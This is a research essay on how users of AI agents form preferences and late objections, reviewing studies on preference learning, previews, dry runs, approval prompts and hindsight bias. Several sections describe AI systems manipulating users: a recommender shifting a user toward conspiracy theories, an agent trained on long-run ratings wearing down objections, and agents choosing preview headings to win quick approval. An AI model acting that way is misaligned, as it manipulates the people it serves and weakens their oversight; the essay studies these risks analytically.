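In four of the five cases, a robot that mistook a learner for someone with settled knowledge did more harm than a robot that did nothing. One reason is that early choices can reinforce themselves. If the person happens to play a mediocre machine repeatedly and the robot takes this for a preference, the robot keeps playing that machine and the person doesn't see a better one. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this can continue forever. A user who accepts one proposal written in a uniform voice could end up in the same position if the agent never shows them a finished proposal in the team's voice.

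When the robot could either play a machine itself or let the human choose, it learned to try all the machines first, then watch which ones the human chose before settling on one. An agent could similarly deliver the first few proposals in different voices before drawing conclusions from what the user asks for.

The person who switched after every loss played poorly alone but, with the robot's help, did nearly as well as the best unassisted player. The robot could infer from each choice whether the last payout had been good. Users who react clearly to every result should likewise be easier to help than users with more refined tastes who rarely comment.

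In this model, the human has to discover θ, but θ is fixed from the start, and a payout does not depend on how the robot presents it. The model therefore describes a user who mispredicts their reaction to a uniform voice better than one whose reaction depends on seeing it next to the draft. The learners were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly real people learn their tastes.

### Intents that appear only under certain conditions

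*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who can't yet say what they want. Each simulated user has a tree of intents that runs from broad to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". This resembles the way dispositions toward broad attributes become specific preferences. A user who has only got as far as "a pet" can't answer "What kind of pet?" but will recognize "a cat" when the assistant suggests or draws one.

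Clarifying questions therefore did little to help these users. When the researchers told one language model to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Another model, given the same instruction, offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

The researchers then trained models to help with discovery and tested one with 75 people. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with the instruction. With about 25 people in each group, these differences amount to one person and three people, respectively.

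Kim and colleagues point out that their simulated users can discover only what they were already disposed to want, so an assistant can't lead them to want anything new. The tree is still a fixed θ, although the user can't see all of it.

Tae Soo Kim, who led this work, has since modeled the circumstances in which real users raise a request. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, some of them from SWE-chat, with a new agent in place of the original one. The developer's recorded messages may no longer fit, since there is no reason to complain about a premature change that the new agent never made. The researchers therefore use a language model to extract what the developer wanted, the criteria for satisfying each intent, and the conditions under which the developer raised or dropped it. During the replay, each intent is in one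 of five states:

- **Blocked:** its conditions have not yet occurred.
- **Open:** its conditions have occurred, so the simulated user can mention it.
- **Raised:** the simulated user has mentioned it.
- **Dropped:** it no longer applies.
- **Abandoned:** the agent has stopped making progress, and the simulated user has given up.

For the proposal, the intent "keep the team's voice" might be blocked until the agent produces a text in a uniform voice. The intent would then become open, and the user would raise it. If the agent kept the team's voice from the start, the intent would stay blocked and the user would never mention it.

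To test whether the simulated users adapted, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two kinds of agent. One repeated actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other avoided them. A good simulation should favor the agent that avoids them, because that agent should complete more work with fewer messages from the user. With SWE-WhatIf, that agent's win rate was 66.3%, counting ties as half a win. With three other user simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not reliably better than chance.

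The model can predict when a known objection will return, but it is less useful for predicting a new one. The simulated user never makes a request that is not in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have prompted the real user to make one. The researchers also assume that users accepted whatever they did not object to.

One recording is weak evidence about the conditions under which a user forms a preference, because a single objection rarely shows what triggered it. Labeling an intent "blocked" also doesn't show whether the user already had the preference or was only disposed to form it.

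### Preferences that change with the agent's actions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that θ is fixed. In its model, θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it from one step to the next.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, so the system loses 100 points. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at 100 points. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore keep exposing him, unless it plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar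 incentive.

An agent that learns from objections could steer its user in a less dramatic way. Suppose it can produce a good uniform proposal more easily than a good one in the team's voice. The user at first rates a uniform proposal at −2 and one in the team's voice at +1. After ten uniform proposals, however, the user is used to them and rates each later one at +3. Over 40 proposals, the totals are:

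- Always the team's voice: 40 × 1 = 40
- Always a uniform voice: 10 × (−2) + 30 × 3 = 70

With these invented numbers, ignoring the user's objections gives a higher total whenever there are more than 25 proposals. By the user's original tastes, however, the 40 uniform proposals are worth −80. Training that rewards high ratings over a long period would be enough to make the agent ignore objections, even if it had no intention to manipulate the user.

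Judging everything by the user's original tastes would remove this incentive, but it could also keep those tastes from improving. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from Charlie, who initially approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. In the proposal example, an agent that followed this rule could likewise prevent the user from learning to judge prose better.

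Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The results come from simplified mathematical examples, so they show which incentives are possible but not how often deployed systems act on them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence is unavoidable and try to limit it. They separate what a system does from how it presents information and asks for input. This distinction is useful for late objections, which may depend on whether the agent shows the draft beside the result. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints:

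- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
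- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement would not stop the agent that steers its user toward a uniform voice, because by the fortieth proposal the user approves. Bounded influence might stop it. This approach compares the user's expected preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline, such as working without the agent, and limits both the sum of the differences and the difference at any single step.

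Suppose the user's concern for the team's voice would have stayed at 7 out of 10 without the agent, but falls to 6, 5 and 4 over three uniform proposals. The differences from 7 are 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. If the limit on the total is 5, the agent exceeds it with the third proposal.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the limits, the measure of difference and the baseline. The baseline is especially difficult because nobody can observe how the same user would have developed without the agent. It is also unclear what the constraint should permit when a preference is new. A user might never have thought about voice if the agent hadn't shown them a text without it. The agent would then have influenced the user by prompting a thoughtful objection, and a strict limit would penalize that just as it would penalize wearing the objection down.

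### Looking for what the user "really" wants

An agent might try to avoid these problems by estimating what the user would want if wording and display had no effect. Some economists take a similar approach, known as preference purification, when people's choices are inconsistent. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

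Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that purification implies each of us has an inner rational agent whose stable preferences our psychology distorts. Rosa, for example, rated the proposal +1 alone and −3 beside the draft. A purifier would subtract the effect of the draft and take +1 as her real preference. But she always sees the proposal either alone or beside something else, and it isn't obvious why her rating of it alone should be more authentic.

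In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three criticisms he identifies in a paper by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden: that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what such preferences are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy them. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) maintain that Hausman's own position still relies on an inner rational agent.

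The most promising defense of purification, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). On this view, an adviser can ask which preference about the proposal would fit best with the rest of what Rosa values, and doesn't have to find a hidden chooser inside her.

This works when her other values are definite enough. If Rosa believes that clients hire people they can recognize, and the uniform text hides who wrote it, the objection follows from her values however the agent displays the text. But more than one answer can be coherent. The MIT students' prices, for example, could be coherent whether they were high or low. An agent could establish that Rosa prefers the team's voice but find that her values don't determine how many hours of extra editing it is worth.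 The agent would then have to leave that decision to her, or choose a default and tell her it had done so.

### How a question can create a preference

To leave a decision to the user, an agent has to ask, and asking can give the user a preference they didn't have before. By asking, the agent suggests that a feature matters, offers a few possible answers and prompts the user to choose one. If the agent then stores the answer as a rule, it may keep applying it after the user has stopped thinking that way.

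In one conversation from CLIPR's user study, the inferred rules differed from what the participant had said. When CLIPR asked whether the participant preferred cold or hot drinks with a meal, the participant answered "Cold, always." CLIPR dropped the reference to meals and wrote the rule "Always serve drinks cold". The participant also wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., and the rule changed this to "after lunch". Each change is small, but someone who likes hot coffee at breakfast would now have a recorded preference against it. An agent could make the same mistake if a user asked for "one voice" in a client's proposal and the agent applied this to the team's internal newsletter.

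A longer conversation gives people more opportunity to think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this with 21 people who judged whether a simulated character behaved respectfully while collecting apples near its neighbors' orchards. Participants first commented on several examples. A language model then guessed which features they relied on and suggested others they might consider. After discussing these, participants commented on examples the model was unsure about, then labeled 50 new scenarios. Another 9 people did the same with moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

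The model predicted participants' labels more accurately when it had the whole reflective dialogue than when it had only their comments on examples. Accuracy rose from 59% to 68% on the apple task and from 53% to 65% on the car task, although the second gain was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Some participants reported that the model's suggestions had changed their definition of respect.

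The improvement is hard to interpret because participants labeled the scenarios after the dialogue, so their labels already reflected any change it had caused. The model may have learned what participants already cared about, or it may have suggested features that they then adopted. A comparison group that labeled the scenarios without any dialogue would show how much the dialogue changed people's judgments.

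Even if the dialogue created preferences, they may have been better considered than a quick answer. A user who has discussed why voice matters, and how it might reduce clarity, has a better basis for deciding than one who clicks "yes". But the dialogues took about 16 minutes on average for the apples and 18 for the cars. That could be worthwhile for a rule that will apply to a year of proposals, but probably not for a single document due on Friday.

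### Acting, asking or delivering a draft

The agent also has to decide whether to consult the user. Suppose it can finish the proposal in a uniform voice and replace the team's version, ask one question about voice first, or deliver the rewrite as a draft and leave the team's version unchanged. The invented figures below are in minutes of the user's time.

If the agent acts without asking, a late objection takes 40 minutes to deal with, because colleagues have already started working on the new version. The question takes 2 minutes to answer and reveals half of the objections in advance. It also creates a preference in 10% of the users who would otherwise not have objected. Whenever a user asks for the team's voice in advance, whether they would have objected later or the question created the preference, reviewing the less uniform text takes 5 extra minutes.

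Reading the draft takes 6 minutes, and dealing with an objection to it takes 10. Assume that the draft brings out every objection the user would have had, and that it also creates one in 10% of the other users. If p is the probability that the user would object to the finished document, the expected costs are:

- Act: 40p
- Ask: 2 + 0.5p × 5 + 0.5p × 40 + 0.1(1 − p) × 5 = 2.5 + 22p
- Draft: 6 + 10 × [p + 0.1(1 − p)] = 7 + 9p

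| Probability of an objection | Act | Ask | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| 30% | 12.0 minutes | 9.1 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| 50% | 20.0 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Acting takes the least time on average when the probability of an objection is below about 14%, and the draft takes the least when it is above about 35%. In between, the agent should ask. If a mistake would be harder to undo, the draft becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability. For example, if the agent were about to send the proposal to the client, and a late objection would add 240 minutes instead of 40, the draft would take the least time on average whenever the probability of an objection was above 4%.

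The origin of an objection affects whether a question can catch it. With a 30% chance of an objection and the original costs, asking is cheaper than acting only if the question catches at least 23% of objections, and cheaper than delivering a draft only if it catches at least 45%. A specific question might easily reach these levels among users who had the preference but forgot to mention it. It will catch few objections from users who would form them only while reading the text. For those users the agent should deliver a draft, or act without one if objections are rare or easy to fix.

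The calculation penalizes every preference that a question or draft creates. This is too harsh if the user ends up with a document they like better, so a fuller version would also include the value of the result.

Counting only minutes would also reward an agent for discouraging objections. If hiding the team's version reduced the probability of an objection from 30% to 10%, the expected time lost by acting would fall from 12 minutes to 4, although the document would be the same. The agent should decide what the user needs to see before it compares expected times, and should not count a drop in objections as time saved if it comes only from showing the user less.

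## What previews and dry runs can and cannot reveal

A draft does not always bring out every objection the user would have to the finished document, although the comparison of acting, asking and delivering a draft assumed that it does. A user can read an accurate preview of the proposal, approve it and object a week later, even though everything the agent predicted came true.

### From the agent's prediction to the user's answer

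In any preview, the agent predicts the result and chooses what to show. The user then imagines living with the result, reacts to what they imagine, and approves or objects. Each later step can fail even when the prediction is correct.

A prediction covers only the features the agent thought of. The agent may be right about the proposal's voice, length and layout but not consider whether it will keep the colleague's story about the client's first factory. The user may then object to losing the story even though none of the agent's predictions were false.

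The agent may also foresee a loss but leave it out of a five-line summary. Coding agents often choose the wrong details to show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show the command the agent plans to run but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run.

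Next, the user has to picture the result from the description. In a preliminary study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate programs through the screen, users struggled to picture a proposed plan accurately before the agent carried it out. A user who reads "one consistent voice" may imagine the style of the team's best writer, while the agent will use a neutral business style.

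Even users who picture the document correctly react to it in their present state, and projection bias leads them to overestimate how much of that reaction will last.

Finally, a user with doubts may still approve because it is late and objecting means explaining what they want instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

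An agent's actions can also differ from its description of them. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. Participants typically looked at the final result first and went back through the steps only afterward, so they were judging the result rather than the plan.

### How much of the result each preview supplies

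Previews differ in how much they leave to the imagination. The table compares four ways of previewing the proposal.

| Preview | What the user gets | What the user still has to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal plan | "I'll give the proposal a single voice" | The text and everything that follows from it |
| List of changes | "Rewrote 46 sentences, cut one story, completed the notes" | How the changes read together |
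| Finished draft | The whole text, with the team's version untouched | Presenting it, colleagues' reactions, the client's reply |
| Reversible trial | A week of working from the new text, with the old one saved | The client's reply, and having no way back |

When an agent is asked to write a draft, the finished draft is itself a dry run. For other tasks, a dry run reveals much less. If the agent's task is to tell a client that the price has gone up, a dry run can show the email but not how the client will react.

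A more detailed preview does not always bring people closer to their eventual reaction. *Brains Like To Keep It Real*, in American Scientist, describes experiments at Caltech in which more than 50 hungry students put a value on snacks. They saw either the snack's name, a high-quality photograph or the snack itself in a tray. On average, they would pay no more after seeing the photograph than after seeing the name, even though the photograph contains far more information, but they would pay 50% more when the snack was in front of them. For a document, the corresponding jump may come between the list of changes and the draft, because a draft is the text itself. This is only an analogy, since hunger doesn't affect how people judge a proposal in the way it affects how they value food.

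A preview that improves people's opinion may not be the one that informs them best. Daugherty (2001) compared descriptions, virtual demonstrations and hands-on trials of a video camera in different orders. People's attitude to the brand improved more when they started with the virtual demonstration, but they learned most about the camera when they handled it before the demonstration.

A reversible trial comes closest to the real result, but it also changes the experience. Like the patients with a reversible ostomy, users in a trial may be slower to get used to the new voice. They may also come to see the new text as their own during the week and object less than they would have on the first day. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

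Most agent actions would allow some kind of trial. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an action that software can reverse may still have lasting effects on people. For example, an agent can restore the jokes it cut from a colleague's section, but the colleague has already read the version without them.

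### Preferences before and after using a product

The closest evidence on whether people still want what they approved comes from consumer products. In 2005 Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust published studies of "feature fatigue", in which a product with many features attracts buyers and then frustrates them. In one study, people chose between models by their features alone, and 66% preferred the model with the most. In a later study, 56% preferred a simpler model after using virtual video players, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business in *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006).

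These percentages come from separate studies, so they don't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. But one of the experiments also compared people's evaluations before and after use. According to *Feature Fatigue*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, people gave more weight to a product's capabilities before using it and more weight to its ease of use afterward.

These people expected products with more features to be harder to use but still chose them. They also added many features when they customized a product themselves, and expertise did not prevent this. Adding information to a preview will therefore not prevent every late objection. A user may already know that the proposal will lose some of the team's voice but give this too little weight until they have to present it, and another line in the list of changes would not help that user.

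Hamilton and Thompson (2007), in *Is There a Substitute for Direct Experience?*, looked for the reason. Participants read about a virtual music player or used it, then described it, and the researchers coded the descriptions for how participants were thinking (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). Those who had used it thought more concretely, about how they would get the benefits rather than what the benefits were.

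People chose between a music player with more songs already loaded and one that was easier to use. Those who had only read about the players were more likely to choose the one with more songs, while those who had tried them were more likely to choose the easier one. Two weeks later, most people in both groups preferred the easier player, according to *Test-drive* (2007), a summary of the research. Other participants who did an unrelated task that encouraged concrete thinking made the same choices as people who had tried the players.

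The unrelated task may have worked because concrete thinking is an easy substitute for a trial, letting people anticipate a preference that use would have revealed anyway. Another possibility is that these preferences shift so easily that even an unrelated exercise can change them, in which case a trial may be just another influence. The answers two weeks later somewhat favor the first explanation, since both groups ended up with the preference the trial had indicated.

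A more direct prompt is to ask people how much they will use something. In five later studies covering four kinds of product, consumers generally did not estimate how often they would use each feature before buying. When they did, they shifted toward products with fewer features, were more satisfied with their choice, and were more willing to recommend it. The higher satisfaction suggests that the estimate improved their choices.

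An agent could apply this idea by asking which paragraphs the user expects to read aloud at the client meeting, or who will have to answer questions about the section on delivery, rather than whether the user likes a uniform voice. A user who pictures a colleague reading out sentences the colleague did not write may discover the objection while it is still easy to address.

The product evidence has limits even within marketing. *Less Is More, Until It Isn't* (Miller, 2015) reports that the pattern reverses for experiences that people buy. AcaWiki's summary of *The Social Utility of Feature Creep* reports that people who expected others to evaluate their choice found products with many features more attractive, even after a trial had shown them how hard the products were to use. Similarly, a user may approve a polished proposal they have read and disliked because their manager will see it.

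Agent tasks are most like products when the user will work with the result every day. An agent's plan to sort a shared drive into forty folders may look impressively thorough, but the user may later find that nobody can locate the invoices. A client proposal is less like a product. People read it only a few times, its voice has little to do with ease of use, and the agent can revise the text, while the buyer of a music player can't change its buttons. The 66% and 56% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many users would turn against a uniform voice. But people who use an agent's results probably also weigh things differently once they have to use them.

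### How a preview can create or suppress an objection

Suppose the agent has rewritten 46 sentences of the proposal in a single style. It could accurately head the preview "Inconsistencies fixed" or "Authors' wording removed". A user who sees the first heading may judge the text by its consistency, which is good, while one who sees the second may look for their colleagues' wording and find it gone.

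Imagine that an agent shows each heading to a different group of 100 similar users, with no text underneath, and gives a third group the full draft with no heading. The numbers who object are invented:

| What the users see | Users who object |
|---|---|
| "Inconsistencies fixed" | 20 of 100 |
| The full draft, without a heading | 40 of 100 |
| "Authors' wording removed" | 55 of 100 |

If users were randomly assigned to the groups, and we ignore chance differences between the groups, at least 20% of users would accept the heading "Inconsistencies fixed" but object to the draft. That heading would delay their objection until after the agent acts. At least 15% would reject the heading "Authors' wording removed" but accept the draft, so that heading would make them object to a document they would have been happy to send.

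Users may be responding sensibly, because they can infer from a heading what the agent considers worth mentioning, as McKenzie and colleagues argue about wording in general. That inference misleads them if the agent chose the heading for another reason, such as getting quick approval. A fairer preview would name the benefit and the loss together, for example "I rewrote 46 sentences for consistency, which removed the story about the factory", and show the lost passage. This still isn't neutral, because something has to come first, but users don't have to find the other standard for judging the edit on their own.

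Users anchor on the first version the agent shows them. An edit with 46 changes will look restrained after a version that rewrites every sentence, but drastic after one that corrects five typos.

The plan on the screen also has an advantage over every alternative, because the user can accept it with one click but has to work out what they want in order to object. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) observed 24 people using a spreadsheet agent with a "plan mode". The agent asked clarifying questions, presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, and waited for the user to start it. Only 10 people made any change to the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so.

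The plans may have been good, since the agent based them on the users' answers. Kumar and colleagues also suggest automation bias, the tendency to defer to what a machine suggests, as a possible explanation. If so, the agent decided which features mattered by choosing what to ask, and decided the rest when it wrote the plan. Users would have felt in control while deciding little themselves, and that feeling may discourage objections.

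### What people do when an agent asks for approval

The same study provides the best available evidence on whether a preview leads users to object earlier. Each participant completed two similar tasks, such as building a household budget and a personal schedule, one with plan mode and one without. The researchers recorded when each person first stated each requirement.

| When the user first stated a requirement | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
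|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| After seeing the plan | 7% | not applicable |
| After seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |

Participants stated an average of about 6.5 new requirements in both conditions. Without plan mode, roughly 2.2 of these came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 0.7 with plan mode. Most of this reduction came from the questions, since participants stated fewer than half a requirement each in response to the plan itself.

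The reason for the missing late requirements is less clear. The questions may have brought them out early, or users who had agreed to a plan may have been more willing to accept the result. The finished spreadsheets had similar features in both conditions, and nearly everyone was satisfied with both, so the results don't clearly favor either explanation. Plan mode took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8 in the other condition. Participants also stopped once they were satisfied with the spreadsheet, so the study didn't test whether they would have objected after living on the budget for a month.

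The nine participants who kept adding requirements after seeing edits in both conditions were more neutral about plan mode than the others. One participant preferred working without it because "You can just change your mind on the fly." For users who find out what they want by seeing the result, a plan may just be an extra step.

Approval is even less reassuring when a plan contains a mistake. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. In one task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but its plan put both transactions in a single step, so the agent would carry out only one. Among people who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the correct outcome, although it never did.

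Letting people edit the plan helped a little there, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But three plans that had scored 5 out of 5 for quality averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after users edited them. Taking part in planning and execution also made the work more demanding for users. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so current agents would make fewer such mistakes, and the one-action-per-step rule was easy to forget. Still, these reviewers were looking for an error with a definite right answer. A matter of taste that the plan never mentions should be harder to spot.

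People give individual actions less attention than plans. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one with a plainly dangerous command during sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

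The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so the figure for people protecting their own files may be higher. Even so, a rough calculation shows how little one click can prove. If people approve 97% of acceptable commands and 86% of dangerous ones, and the two kinds are equally likely, an approval raises the probability that the command is acceptable from 50% to just 53%:

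0.97 / (0.97 + 0.86) = 0.53

An approved plan is probably better evidence, because users refuse plans often enough that accepting one looks like a decision.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines will change, reported fewer careless approvals for four of the seven types of action. This may be because people review better when they have something concrete to look at, or because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

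Outside software, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action, and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Of this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it add travel insurance or read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling.

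These approvals may not be mistakes. Someone who had never thought about a $12 insurance policy may be glad to be offered one, just as a user may welcome a uniform voice they never requested. But before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the agent to handle the same actions, and the outcomes matched those preferences only about 75% of the time. Either the situation changed some people's minds or they approved things without thinking of what they had said.

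Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because these users saw requests only where they had chosen "ask". Still, it shows that users who want to be consulted don't necessarily intend to refuse. Every group reported feeling highly in control, including this one, which blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

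People rely less on approving actions beforehand as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced previews with watching the work as it appears. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections and only 5% were to change requirements partway through. As with the SWE-chat labels, some of the corrections may express preferences that users formed while watching.

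### Showing the criteria before the work

An agent can also preview how it will judge the options without showing the result. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, propose this for agents that search the web and write reports. They asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. In some prompts, they asked for special attention to long-term growth potential without saying how to judge it.

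Six of the growth reports named a company with stronger growth prospects. The four from the OpenAI agent took risk or predictability into account and chose Microsoft. The two from the Anthropic agent went by how fast each company was growing and chose Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth. Six reports are too few to show how either agent usually behaves, but they show that an agent can follow an instruction and still decide for itself what a word in it means, and that this decision can determine the answer.

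Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent should show its proposed criteria before it starts, so that the user can choose or change them. The report would then show the criterion behind each judgment and whether the user or the agent chose it. After reading it, the user could revise the criteria again. They have not yet tested any of this with users.

The proposal has two strengths. A user can read "growth means speed, not steadiness" in seconds, which is much faster than reading a draft. A record of who introduced each criterion would also make it much easier to trace a late objection. If the agent proposed "consistent style" for the client document and the user merely left it in place, that is weak evidence that the user ever cared about consistency.

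But a list of criteria has the same weaknesses as other previews. Users may accept sensible-sounding items they have no view on, and they are unlikely to notice that a criterion such as "sounds like our team" is missing. It might help to warn them that such lists usually omit about half of what people care about, since a similar warning helped the business students. Users can also accept a criterion and still object to what follows from it, as when someone who sincerely agrees that clarity matters is dismayed by what the agent cuts to achieve it.

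Letting users revise their criteria after reading deals with this problem, but it also lets them pick criteria that give the answer they wanted. A user who owns Alphabet shares may read that Microsoft has better prospects, decide that they meant speed all along, and get the answer they hoped for. They might equally have discovered something real about what they value. The agent cannot tell which happened, but it can keep both sets of criteria and show how the conclusion changes between them. The user can then see that the ranking depends on the criteria and decide whether they would defend their choice to someone else.

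### What approval of a preview establishes

Approving a preview gives the agent permission to do what the preview showed. If the user read "I'll give the proposal a single voice" and told the agent to go ahead, they can't fairly complain that it lacked permission to change the voice. The permission is valid even if the user dislikes the result, just as a patient who hates the scar still consented to the operation.

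However, the permission covers only what the preview described. "A single voice" does not obviously cover deleting the factory story, and permission to run a setup script does not cover whatever the script deletes. Users did not agree to an effect if they could not reasonably have worked it out from the preview, or if the agent chose a heading that steered them away from it. When users approve dozens of requests an hour, a click may satisfy a consent rule without reflecting any decision.

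Approval is even weaker evidence of what the user wants, and its strength depends on the preview. A user who approves a draft after reading all of it probably has no strong objection to the text that day, and one who approves a one-line plan probably has no strong objection to whatever they pictured. Neither approval shows how the user will feel when they present the proposal, and neither is a good basis for a rule about future documents. A user can therefore approve honestly and object later without having changed their mind or forgotten anything.

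An agent that treats approval this way should save the preview along with the answer, including the preview's exact wording and whether the user opened the draft. Otherwise the record may show only that "the user approved a uniform voice", when the user actually clicked on "Inconsistencies fixed". The agent should also state in its request whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts, because users commit to less by saying "go ahead" when they know they can go back. For the proposal, that means keeping the team's version at least until the user has presented the new one to the client.

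## Judging the agent after the result is known

A user who approved a single voice and objects a week later knows something that neither they nor the agent knew when the user approved it. If they say "you should have known", they may be asking whether the agent was at fault, whether someone should repair the result, or what the agent should do differently next time.

Fault depends on what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, before it acted. Repair depends on what the user wants now and what the change would cost. Learning depends on whether the objection predicts anything about later tasks. The answers can differ:

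- The agent had no sign that voice mattered and left the team's draft untouched. It did nothing wrong, but it should still restore the voice, because the user wants it and the change takes a minute.
- The agent cut the story about the client's first factory and didn't mention it. It then turned out that the client had closed that factory after an accident, and the whole team was glad the story had gone. The agent was at fault for hiding the cut, but nobody should put the story back.
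- The client signed before the user objected. There is nothing left to repair and perhaps nobody to blame, but the agent should write the next proposal differently.

A user can also object when the agent decided well. The earlier comparison of acting, asking and delivering a draft used invented times, and acting took the least time whenever the chance of an objection was below about 14%. An agent that faces a 10% chance in each of ten similar cases should therefore act every time and expect about one objection. The user who objects sees only their own case, in which a question would have helped.

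### How an outcome colors the judgment of a decision

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Others did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the four as the actual outcome.

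| Outcome of the war | Estimate without a reported outcome | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across six versions of the experiment, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who were not told, in all 24 comparisons and by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when students had to guess what people who did not know the outcome had answered.

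Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Similarly, a user who dislikes the uniform voice may reread their request, notice the words "a client we've known for ten years", and take them for an obvious hint.

On average, telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they assigned to it. If the chance of an objection was really 10%, the odds were 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18%. The agent should have asked only if the chance was at least 14%, so an effect of this size would be enough to make its correct decision not to ask look careless.

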